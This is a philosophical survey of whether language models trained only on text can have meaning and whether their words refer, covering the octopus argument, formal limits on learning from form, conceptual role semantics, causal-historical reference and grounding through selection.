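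In a second example, a model trains on well-formed code in the programming language Java, taken from GitHub, but never sees a program run or a program's inputs paired with its outputs. The researchers then ask it to execute a program. In a third example, the model trains on huge collections of English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must count the jumping dogs in a new photograph. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but argue that someone who knew what Java or English expressions mean could pass them, and that the training data leave out what the model would need.

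These examples are meant to support two claims. The first is that a system without grounding would eventually write something that exposed the problem. The second is that its words would lack meaning even if nobody noticed. There is now considerable evidence against the first claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and in their own version of the story the castaways may never detect the octopus. Bender and Koller had argued that an octopus without meanings would need to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. But a model that has learned general patterns can answer questions it has never seen.

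This does not refute the second claim. Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But they also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If passing such a test would not be evidence of understanding, then failing it is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, and their argument has to rest on its premises.

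### What text records about the world

The first premise is partly a choice of definition, and philosophers who identify meaning with conceptual role reject it. Bender and Koller acknowledge that neural networks learn which words are similar, but regard similarity as only a weak reflection of meaning. They and their critics may therefore agree about much of what a model has learned but disagree about whether to call it meaning.

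The third premise is the weakest as a general rule. People often learn about one thing from data about another, when the first causes the second. Trees in dry regions tend to grow wide rings in wet years and narrow ones in dry years, so a record of ring widths contains information about rain. A program that had only the widths could learn that good and bad years come in runs, and use this to predict the next ring better. It would then have a state that tracked rainfall, though nothing else would connect that state to water. Text is similar, except that it records much more. People write "the glass broke" more often after a fall onto stone partly because glasses do break on stone. *Understanding AI* (2024) likewise argues that models already have an elementary grounding because large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world", but doesn't explain at that point more exactly how the mirroring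 works.

The tree-ring program also supports the other side's argument. It recovers the pattern of rainfall, but something else that varies in the same way could have the same pattern. The reply is therefore more convincing about relational structure than about reference. How many other things would fit the pattern in a whole library of text is an empirical question, and so is whether anyone could use that pattern to match unlabelled words with unlabelled photographs. If someone could, Bender and Koller's third example would be possible after all.

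Their second premise also needs qualifying, because some text comes with evidence of what it means. Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which programmers write down what a piece of code should produce, for example that `add(2, 3)` should equal 5. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could use such tests to learn what Java programs do, but they argue that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, which would be a form of grounding. This equipping step may be unnecessary, because next-token prediction already rewards a model for getting the 5 right, even if nobody tells it that the line is a test. The model would still have to generalise from the tests to programs that have none.

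Ordinary writing contains similar evidence in descriptions, instructions and conversations. When someone asks for the lemon and is told "No, that's a lime", the exchange records a mistake about an object and its correction. The two speakers could see the object, but the reader cannot.

Bender and Koller add that children do not learn language this way. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. Toddlers learn a new name more readily when the speaker is attending to the same object as they are. These studies are good evidence about how small children learn, but they do not show that other learners, particularly those with trillions of words, must learn the same way. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and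 colleagues concluded that it was not obvious that large models could achieve understanding, but that there was no definitive reason to think they couldn't.

### A theorem about unit tests

The disagreement over unit tests is precise enough to study mathematically. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked what a learner could work out from an unlimited supply of perfectly reliable tests. Merrill's proof that the probabilities of texts can reveal which sentences entail which came a year later.

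The learner receives answers to assertion queries, which test whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. For example, the answer for `2+2` and `4` is yes. The learner never receives the value itself. Real code contains only the assertions that programmers happened to write, so this learner has a great advantage over a language model. English has rough counterparts to these assertions, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which equates two ways of referring to a cat.

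The learner does not have to find out what the expressions refer to. It has to produce a representation of each expression, from which a second program can tell whether any two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. If $\mu(e)$ is the representation of expression $e$, and $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ is its true value in context $\kappa$, there must be a program $\delta$ such that

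$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa)$$

for every context and every pair of expressions that are valid in it. The second program cannot make queries of its own, so everything it needs has to be in the representations.

Emulation is possible if the language is strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Arithmetic with whole numbers and plus signs is like this, since `2+6` is 8 wherever it occurs. To represent `2+6`, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals `2+6`. It stops at the first match, `8`, and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. The search for `4+4` also stops at `8`, so the two expressions get the same representation, while `3+6` gets a different one. The search always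 ends because the list includes the expression itself.

This learner acquires only the relations among expressions. It sorts every expression correctly, though nothing indicates to it that the expressions are about quantities.

Strong transparency fails as soon as a language has variables. In a program that sets `x = 2`, the expression `x + 6` equals 8, and in another program it equals something else. Pronouns work similarly, since "she" refers to different people in different conversations. To show that this can make emulation impossible, Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages from programs like this one:

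```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

The 7 can be any number and varies from program to program. `M` is a fixed number, possibly infinite, that the learner does not know. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second program can determine, for every number in place of 7, whether they have the same value.

Suppose `M` is infinite. Then `leq()` is true in every program, and every query gets the answer "same". The learner must stop asking at some point, say after trying numbers up to 1,000. If `M` were 1,001 instead, the learner would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But for numbers from 1,001 up, `leq()` is false if `M` is 1,001 and true if `M` is infinite, so the learner must be wrong in one of the two cases. If it asks more questions before stopping, the same problem arises with a larger finite `M`.

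Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved a theorem about natural language, though they sketch an English version of their argument using sentences about an unnamed number. They expect English to be harder than code because the meaning of words such as "that" depends on the surroundings as well as on the text. They also point out that their standard allows no errors, whereas people who understand a language still make mistakes.

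The result also may not tell us much about text in particular. The proof depends on `M` possibly being infinite. If the learner knew that `M` was finite, it could try 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer changed. If it only had to deal with numbers up to a million, about 20 well-chosen queries would be enough, since each could halve the remaining range. A person who could run the programs but not look up `M` would face the same problem, because any finite number of runs leaves the same two possibilities open. Seeing the world does not help, because the difficulty comes from having only finite evidence about an unlimited range of numbers. Merrill's later result about entailment is more favourable because it assumes a learner that knows the exact probability of every text, which is far more information than any finite list of answers provides.

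The theorem shows that for some languages, no number of assertions is enough for a learner to reconstruct the semantics, but it does not establish that English is one of them.

### What a sentence leaves out

A newer formal result concerns the speaker's intent, which is closer to what Bender and Koller meant by meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start from an example of Wittgenstein's in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to a workmate, who understands that he should bring one. The word alone does not tell the listener this. Let $M$ be the intended meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, which includes the situation and everything that people have said before. The uncertainty about $M$ for someone who has only the utterance is

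$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and it is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The second is the information that only the context can supply. Cheng and Cotterell then use a standard inequality from information theory to limit the probability $p$ that any method can recover the intended meaning from the utterance:

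$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible meanings and $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. If "Slab!" is equally likely to mean "bring it", "drop it", "hold it" or "look out", then $H(M \mid U)$ is 2 bits, and the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality is 0.25, the same as random guessing. More training data cannot raise this limit, because the information is not in the word.

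One test of the limit used about 900,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can infer, and did so in 20% of these lines. A program had to name the pronoun from a language model's internal vectors for the line. The calculated limit was about 93% accuracy. A simple rule that gives the pronoun if it is present and otherwise guesses "I" reached 85%, and none of the six models did much better. Three of the models had also been trained on images, which made no real difference.

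That last finding suggests that the theorem's limit depends on what readers have in front of them, whatever their training. It applies to anyone reading an isolated line, including a Chinese speaker who cannot see the programme. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, so their tests withhold material that a language model would normally have. The theorem is good evidence that writing often fails to determine what its author meant, but weaker evidence about whether a model can learn what "slab" means, since a builder can misjudge what a shout was for and still know what a slab is.

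### Does thinking need senses?

Embodied cognition is the theory that thinking depends on the systems the body uses to perceive and act. Its supporters give a psychological reason to doubt that text is enough. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that understanding "lemon" involves partly re-creating the states of seeing, smelling and handling lemons. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the "transduction problem" he raised in 1999, which is that theories in which concepts are stored as arbitrary symbols need to explain how perceptual experience turns into those symbols. Barsalou went further than Harnad, who wanted symbols to be connected to perception, by arguing that concepts are themselves perceptual.

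In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson used this kind of theory to criticize latent semantic analysis, the program that had passed a vocabulary test by counting words in passages. They asked people about unfamiliar situations, such as protecting your face from the wind with a newspaper or with a matchbook. People easily saw that the first makes sense and the second doesn't. Glenberg and Robertson proposed that people do this by connecting the words to objects, or to perceptual memories of them, and considering what those objects allow a person to do. They argued that statistics of word use could not, even in principle, cover situations that nobody had written about. That conclusion is too strong if a model can learn from text that newspapers are large and matchbooks small, and then apply this to wind. How well models actually predict people's judgements about perception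 and action has to be measured.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) rejects a general principle behind many of these objections, that thought requires the capacity to sense. Critics often conclude from this principle that language models do not think, because they cannot sense. Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery.

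The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an early relative of the idea of a pure thinker. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they cannot touch. Avicenna held that this man would still be aware that he exists. The man is not a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers suggests starting with a system that thinks only about arithmetic, from simple sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 up to a proof that the prime numbers never run out. We seem able to conceive of such a system, and Chalmers argues that what we can conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

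One reason that Chalmers thinks might count is Barsalou's theory, if it applies to all concepts. He grants that a concept such as *red* may consist partly of sensory representations, but finds this much less plausible for *two*. He reports that current evidence supports a mixed view of human concepts, with non-sensory representations especially important in mathematics. Another possible reason is that thoughts depend on relations to the environment. Chalmers accepts this for *water*, following an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, but not for every thought. He gives similar answers to the claims that all thought depends on the body or on action.

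The argument relies on inferring what is possible from what is conceivable, which many philosophers distrust. Chalmers also acknowledges that a human born without any working senses would very probably never think. Even if pure thinkers are possible, it does not follow that training on text produces one. Chalmers does not argue that language models think, only that their lack of senses does not by itself prove that they can't.

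If, as he concedes, the meaning of *red* requires the senses and the meaning of *water* requires a relation to water, then *lemon* may require both, while *seven* and *therefore* may require neither. On that view, whether text can supply meaning has no single answer, because it varies from word to word and between parts of the same concept.

### Borrowed grounding and grounding without a body

Two recent papers accept that meaning needs grounding but disagree about how a computer might obtain it. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that grounding does not require a physical body. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They say prediction requires no grounding and cite language models as proof. They argue that the other three do require it, because a system needs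 something outside its symbols to make one outcome better than another and to show it the effects of its actions. That something can be digital, as in their example of a language model that browses the internet, writes and runs its own code, and tries to earn a set amount of money, while a person handles obstacles such as identity checks.

This plausibly explains how a model could ground words such as "file" and "delete", since deleting a file has an effect that the model can check. It works less well for "lemon", and it doesn't apply to a text-only base model, which does not act on anything. The conclusion also depends on Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence, as they recognise.

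Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models do not solve the grounding problem but get around it, by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person consults reliable sources and interprets them. A language model turns a prompt into output, which a person then interprets. In their notation, $h$ is the situation of the person asking, and the model succeeds when

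$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

For a model to succeed, every claim a reader takes from its output must be one that an ideal human reader could have drawn from the sources. If the sources support only "lemons are sour" and "lemons are citrus fruits", a model that outputs "lemons are sour" succeeds. A model that adds "lemons grow underground" fails, and Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination. Under their definition, a true claim is a hallucination if the sources don't support it, and a false claim that comes from the sources is not a hallucination.

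People also have a direct route to the world through experience, but Floridi and colleagues' diagram has no such route for the model. They conclude that whatever competence the model appears to have derives from human experience and social practice. It is hard to dispute that a text-only base model relies on other people's contact with lemons. But they set up the diagram without a direct route for the model, so it cannot settle whether secondhand contact is enough for meaning. Someone who has only read about yuzu also relies on other people's contact with the fruit, and can still refer to it.

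## Can a model's words refer to things it has never encountered?

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms. If he had pointed at a beech and said "That's an elm", he would have been wrong, which is possible only if his word already referred to a different kind of tree. A text-only base model has never encountered either tree, though its training text probably includes more sentences about elms than Putnam ever read. Whether the "elm" in its output refers to elms depends on what made Putnam's word refer to them, and philosophers disagree about that.

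Whether a model's words refer to things is a narrower question than whether the model understands those words. The word "elm" on a photocopy refers to elms, even though the photocopier doesn't understand what an elm is. Several philosophers in this debate ask only about the words in a model's output and leave open whether the model itself refers to things as a speaker does.

### Meaning as a place in a web

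Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answered Bender and Koller's octopus story by denying that meaning comes from reference. Many meaningful expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", have no referent. Their main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. Anyone who knows the word can see that these would count as stamps, even though nobody learned it from such examples, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On their view, the word's meaning lies in its links to paying, letters and delivery. This is conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a web of other concepts.

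If the theory is right, what a model means depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so we cannot determine it from the model's training objective. Piantadosi and Hill expect that a learner could infer these relations from text, because people used their concepts to write it. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from comparing models' representations with people's judgements.

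In a model with enough training text, "elm" will be linked to timber, Dutch elm disease and leaves with lopsided bases, and "beech" will be linked to different things. Putnam, by contrast, knew little more than that both were large trees that lose their leaves, so the two words had almost the same role for him. If a word's role determined what it refers to, he would have been referring to the same trees with both words.

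A richer conceptual role doesn't remove the difficulty. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have written the same things about "water" while referring to different liquids. Suppose Twin Earth also has a different tree that matches the elm in every respect anyone has written about. Two models, one trained on each planet's libraries, could then end up with identical weights, and we could not determine from conceptual role which tree either model's "elm" referred to.

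Ned Block, a leading defender of conceptual role semantics, proposed a version in 1986 with two factors of meaning, a concept's role inside the head and its relation to the world outside. A text-only model might acquire much of the role, but we would need another theory to decide whether it has the relation.

Word vectors may not capture even a word's full conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role semantics has traditionally required sensitivity to inferences and to the way concepts combine. The vector for "elm" may lie close to those for both "beech" and "tree", but closeness alone does not show that an elm is always a tree and never a beech.

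Roles also vary from person to person. A forester's "elm" has hundreds of links that a city child's lacks. If the meaning is the whole role, the forester and the child mean different things by the word, and it is hard to see how they could disagree about elms. Philosophers call this the problem of holism. The usual reply is that similar roles are enough. Piantadosi and Hill hold a similar view, that meaning comes in degrees, so "water" had some meaning before anyone discovered H₂O and gained more afterwards. A model's "elm" could then mean roughly what ours does, though the theory doesn't specify how much similarity is enough.

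For most people, knowing about elms also involves seeing and doing things, such as recognising one or parking in its shade. Piantadosi and Hill concede that text-only models lack these links to perception and action. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. Reference surely matters for "elm", though it is plausibly irrelevant to "wit".

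In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) challenge the theory that a word gets its meaning from its role in inference. They use the word "and", for which the theory looks most plausible, because its role seems to consist of simple rules, such as that "A and B" lets you infer A. But an electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern, giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and its 1s may stand for a high voltage or a lit lamp. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a system following this pattern means "and" only if the items it joins already express something true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, accept that inferential role may be enough for logical words, since these do not stand for things in the world. "Elm" does, so on neither view is its inferential role enough to give it a referent.

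### Borrowing a word

Putnam and Saul Kripke offered an alternative to the idea that a word refers to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this alternative with Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and knows nothing else about him. The sentence credits Peano with proving arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though Gödel is the man who fits his belief.

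Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. In Kripke's simplified picture, somebody once gave Peano the name, others picked it up, and the chain of use eventually reached Luke. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. He could refer to elms without being able to recognise one, because he used "elm" for whatever tree botanists call an elm.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models, in reply to the objection that a text-only model receives only strings of symbols. They argue that these strings have histories. The people who wrote about elms in the training text belonged to a community whose use of the word leads back to actual trees. If the model belongs to that community too, its "elm" refers to elms, even if everything it outputs about them is false. If ants happened to trace the letters "elm" in sand, the mark would refer to nothing, because no history of use would connect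 it to the trees.

They claim only that isolation from the world doesn't by itself exclude models from our linguistic community, not that models belong to it. They describe Izzy, a man isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the outside is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. But Izzy has wants and intentions, as when he pleads to get out in one of his imagined messages, and whether a model has anything like them is part of the dispute.

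If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference is weak evidence of understanding, because someone like Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Conceptual role, in turn, doesn't guarantee reference, since a system could have a large body of connected knowledge about elms with nothing linking it to actual elms.

### Must the borrower intend to borrow?

Kripke held that history is not enough, because a person who picks up a name must also intend it to keep the reference it had for whoever passed it on. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his use of the name has the right history but refers to the aardvark.

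Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since small children borrow words without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model could have one. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that their account needs intentions, because a word's history alone does not explain its reference. Every sample of water in the history of the word "water" also contained oxygen, so that history connects the word to both and does not explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Likewise, everyone who has used "elm" in front of an elm was also in front of a tree, bark and cellulose. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could settle what "water" refers to, but finds that chemists use the word differently in different tasks.

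This is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference, but a weaker objection to the case for models. The puzzle is how "elm" first came to refer to elms. Human speakers managed that, perhaps by having intentions, and a model would only have to inherit the result. So the disagreement is still about whether inheriting a word's reference requires an intention.

Koch argues in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that a model's words can refer without the intention Kripke requires of speakers, which is to use a name as the people they learned it from do. Kripke needed this requirement to exclude people who break with earlier usage, such as someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Koch thinks a model isn't free to do that, because its developers built it to use words as they are used in the training text, and that this design provides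 the continuity that intentions provide in people. Mitchell Green objected that models process words quite differently from people and cannot, for example, describe a red beach ball in front of them. Koch answers that his claim is about what developers designed models to do, whatever the mechanism, and that a person who couldn't see the ball could still refer to things by name.

Green prefers an account based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a particular language. You can perform one without knowing what the words mean, as when a visitor repeats a Swahili sentence. Green argues that sensitivity to grammar is enough to perform a phatic act, and that language models have it. Koch replies that phatic acts also require intentions, since a cough that happens to sound like "go" is not an utterance of the word. *Does ChatGPT refer with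 Names?* rejects a different part of Koch's argument, holding that ChatGPT's outputs can be meaningful and true or false even though its uses of names are not links in a human chain of communication.

### Are models like libraries?

One way to avoid the question of intentions is to treat the meaning of a model's output as secondhand. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on information people have created. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call a version of this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and so does the name in each printed copy, even one made by accident when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference basic and that of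 the copies derivative. By their definition, only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the philosopher Jessica Pepp has also compared a model's output to that of a copying device.

But models mostly output sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks words at random from a collection of texts. Each word it copies refers, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words were combined by chance. A second program takes a sentence from the collection and replaces the name in it with another. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original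 sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model has to preserve the intelligibility of its training text for its own words to have meaning. Preserving grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly output intelligible text, while models trained on gibberish would presumably output gibberish. So a base model's "The elm by the gate is dying" could be meaningful even if no one has written that sentence, because "elm" would get its reference from the training text. This account doesn't require post-training or intentions in the model.

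Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility. If a community's language had the same grammar and sentences as English but very different meanings, a model trained on its writings would have the same weights as one trained on ours. But the example seems to favour the other side. Speakers of that language would find their model's output as intelligible as we find our model's, and each word would carry the meaning it had in their books, just as it would in a photocopy.

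### Names that nobody has used before

Names that a model coins are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed after a change of power. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but if no one had used it for him before, it cannot have inherited that reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald also describe an even harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and then uses those names to describe it, so that both the names and the things named are new. They expected models to manage this but did not test it systematically.

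If these names refer, and if a model can only have derivative reference, some human must supply the missing intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether raters supply it during preference tuning, but they think a base model would do the task well enough that its names would have an equal claim to refer. The model's creators might have meant all its output to be meaningful, as the makers of a thermometer mean every reading to stand for a temperature. But one team could build a model for chatting and another could build the same model for scoring sentences, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred. The user might intend the name to stand for someone, but a program could have generated the prompt at random. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate, although a reader could make equal sense of a sentence the wind had drawn in sand, and that sentence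 would mean nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Saying that a customer bought coffee because she wanted it is much simpler than explaining the purchase cell by cell, and it also predicts what she would do if the shop were closed. Gravity already explains why an apple falls, so attributing a desire to the apple adds nothing. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should treat coined names as some evidence that models have intentions.

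The evidence is weaker for a base model than for ChatGPT. A base model's training text contains riddles, novels that give real people false names, and other uses of pseudonyms, so the model could continue such a text consistently by imitating an author who had someone in mind. Imitating an intention well might amount to having one. Interpretationists may well say so, but their critics will not accept it.

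### The case that models mean nothing

Many sceptics think good behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence for understanding. Lisa Miracchi Titus argued in 2024 that ChatGPT lacks semantic understanding. On her view, a system that uses statistics about which words occur together can behave as though it understands those words even if their meanings play no part in how it works.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the most detailed version of the case. Their main example is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and would naturally take her to be talking about that. But what she said is false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the same holds for words in general. Any string of letters could mean indefinitely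 many things in different possible languages, and a speaker's attitudes help connect her words to the conventions of a particular language. These attitudes need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that leads her to say "bat".

They deny that models have even this. Tokens often do not correspond to units of meaning, and training adjusts a model only to predict tokens. The same type of network could learn from protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and they see nothing in the network's vectors that shows the data is language. When we find meaning in a model's output, we are in effect pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as we might with an ant's trail. They call what we find "ersatz meaning".

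A model starts with the same vector for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the equipment, but its later layers compute different vectors for the two meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore mistaken in the part of this argument where they write that the vector is the same for both. If the animal vector leads a model to output "bat", the process looks rather like their own account of an unconscious intention. The point about the fish applies to neurons as well as models, since a neuron also receives only signals from other cells, whatever those signals are about.

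This leaves their better question, which is close to Titus's, of whether the model's vector stands for the animal or only for a way people use a word. To answer it, we need to know what makes any internal state, in a brain or a network, stand for something.

### What an internal state is for

When Coelho Mollo and Millière set out the vector grounding problem, they distinguished five things that researchers mean by "grounding". For the word "elm", relational grounding is a link to other words, such as "tree". Sensorimotor grounding links the word to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as an image of the leaves. Epistemic grounding links it to entries in a database. Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they are using the word in the same way. Referential grounding connects the word to actual elms.

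Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This counts against Harnad's proposal to ground symbols in perception, since an internal image of an elm is also a representation, and something has to explain why it is about elms. For the same reason, adding photographs to a model's training may not help. They discuss CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with their captions. This training gives its words a limited sensorimotor grounding, but they doubt that it gives CLIP's internal states the function of tracking things in the world.

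On a widely held view in the philosophy of mind, an internal state must meet two conditions to represent something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from a history of selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. Having a function makes error possible. When an optical illusion makes such a neuron fire where there is no edge, the neuron misrepresents the scene, because it has failed to do what evolution selected it to do.

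Models can plausibly satisfy the condition about information. People who had seen elms wrote sentences that depended on what elms are like, and a model's states depend on those sentences. Most of us know about enriched uranium only through other people, but our thoughts are still about uranium.

The condition about selection is harder to meet. Next-token prediction selects for predicting the token that comes next in the text, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. If the training text includes a school essay with the sentence "The elm is a conifer," a model that gives "conifer" a high probability there has a lower loss than one that favors a true completion. It is therefore doubtful that training gives any state the job of tracking elms and not just sentences about elms. Patrick Butlin took a similar view in 2021. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he held that the externalist approach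 of Kripke and Putnam supports reference for chatbots but not for language models alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that preference tuning can supply the missing function. For example, judges might compare pairs of answers purely on factual accuracy. If a model answers "beech" once and "elm" once when asked which tree has smooth grey bark, the judges prefer "beech", and tuning makes such answers more probable. Internal states that help to produce true answers persist because they carry information about trees. A state can have a function and sometimes fail at it, so the model doesn't have to be right every time. But the argument covers only subjects on which the tuning rewarded accuracy. If the judges never saw an answer about trees, "elm" might remain ungrounded.

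The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should decide whether a model's words have meaning, given that most of the model's abilities come from earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters, since many simple animals have internal states that are about things. Another worry is that judges reward what they believe. A judge who thinks elms are conifers will prefer the false answer, so tuning might select internal states that track judges' opinions about elms rather than elms themselves.

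Because the theory makes reference depend on a model's history, it implies that two identical models could differ in whether their words refer. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives the example of a base model already so good that tuning leaves all its weights unchanged. The tuned copy's words would refer and the untuned copy's would not. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept conclusions of this kind. They hold that if random initialisation happened to produce the weights of a fully trained model, its states would represent nothing, because nothing would have selected them for any purpose. How much this counts against the theory depends on how strongly you feel that identical systems must mean the same things.

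Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that prediction alone can ground a model's representations, because a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation it describes than by storing many descriptions of that situation. Their best example is a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal record of the board. But the rules of Othello strictly limit which moves can come next, and people writing about elms follow no such rules. They therefore expect prediction alone to ground representations only in limited domains.

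Those who argue that a model's words can refer to things it has never encountered do not claim that the model would therefore understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would make the model's statements about elms true or false even without a reader to interpret them.

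### Where the positions differ

Søgaard sorts the debate by whether researchers credit models with inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, or referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. Researchers also disagree about the source of reference. Some look to external causes, such as the chains of use that Kripke described, and others to internal ones, such as a similarity between the structure of the model's representations and that of the world. Another group attributes reference only to chatbots trained on human feedback. Søgaard places Butlin in this group, along with Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose argument about prediction alone had not yet appeared in its present form. Søgaard credits both base models and chatbots with both kinds of semantics and accepts both sources of reference. Chains of use would be the natural source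 of reference for proper names, and internal structure for colours.

His evidence for the internal source is that researchers have matched words across languages without a dictionary, by aligning the structures of separately trained representations. He calls the result weak reference because it connects a model's representations to other representations, not to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière would object that grounding has to supply the missing connection to the world. Even if a text model's "elm" lined up with an image network's representation of elms, we would still need to know why the image network's representation is about elms.

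The table gives the verdict of each theory on the word "elm" in a text-only base model and in the same model after post-training.

| Theory | What "elm" requires | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | The right relations to other concepts, with reference as an optional part | Has part of the meaning, without a link to trees | Much the same |
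| Two factors (Block) | The right role and a separate relation to elms | Has part of the role; the relation depends on another theory | Much the same |
| History and community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Membership of a community whose word leads back to elms | Refers if the model counts as a member | Stronger case, since the model converses with people |
| History and intention (Kripke, Ostertag) | An intention to keep the word's reference | Refers only if the model has such an intention | Same condition |
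| History and design (Koch) | A design that keeps the model's usage continuous with the training text | Refers | Refers |
| Derivative meaning (Lederman and Mahowald) | A causal link to meaningful text and sensitivity to intelligibility | Refers at second hand; coined names are a problem | Same |
| Speaker's attitudes (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | A concept of elms that leads the speaker to use the word | Does not refer | Does not refer |
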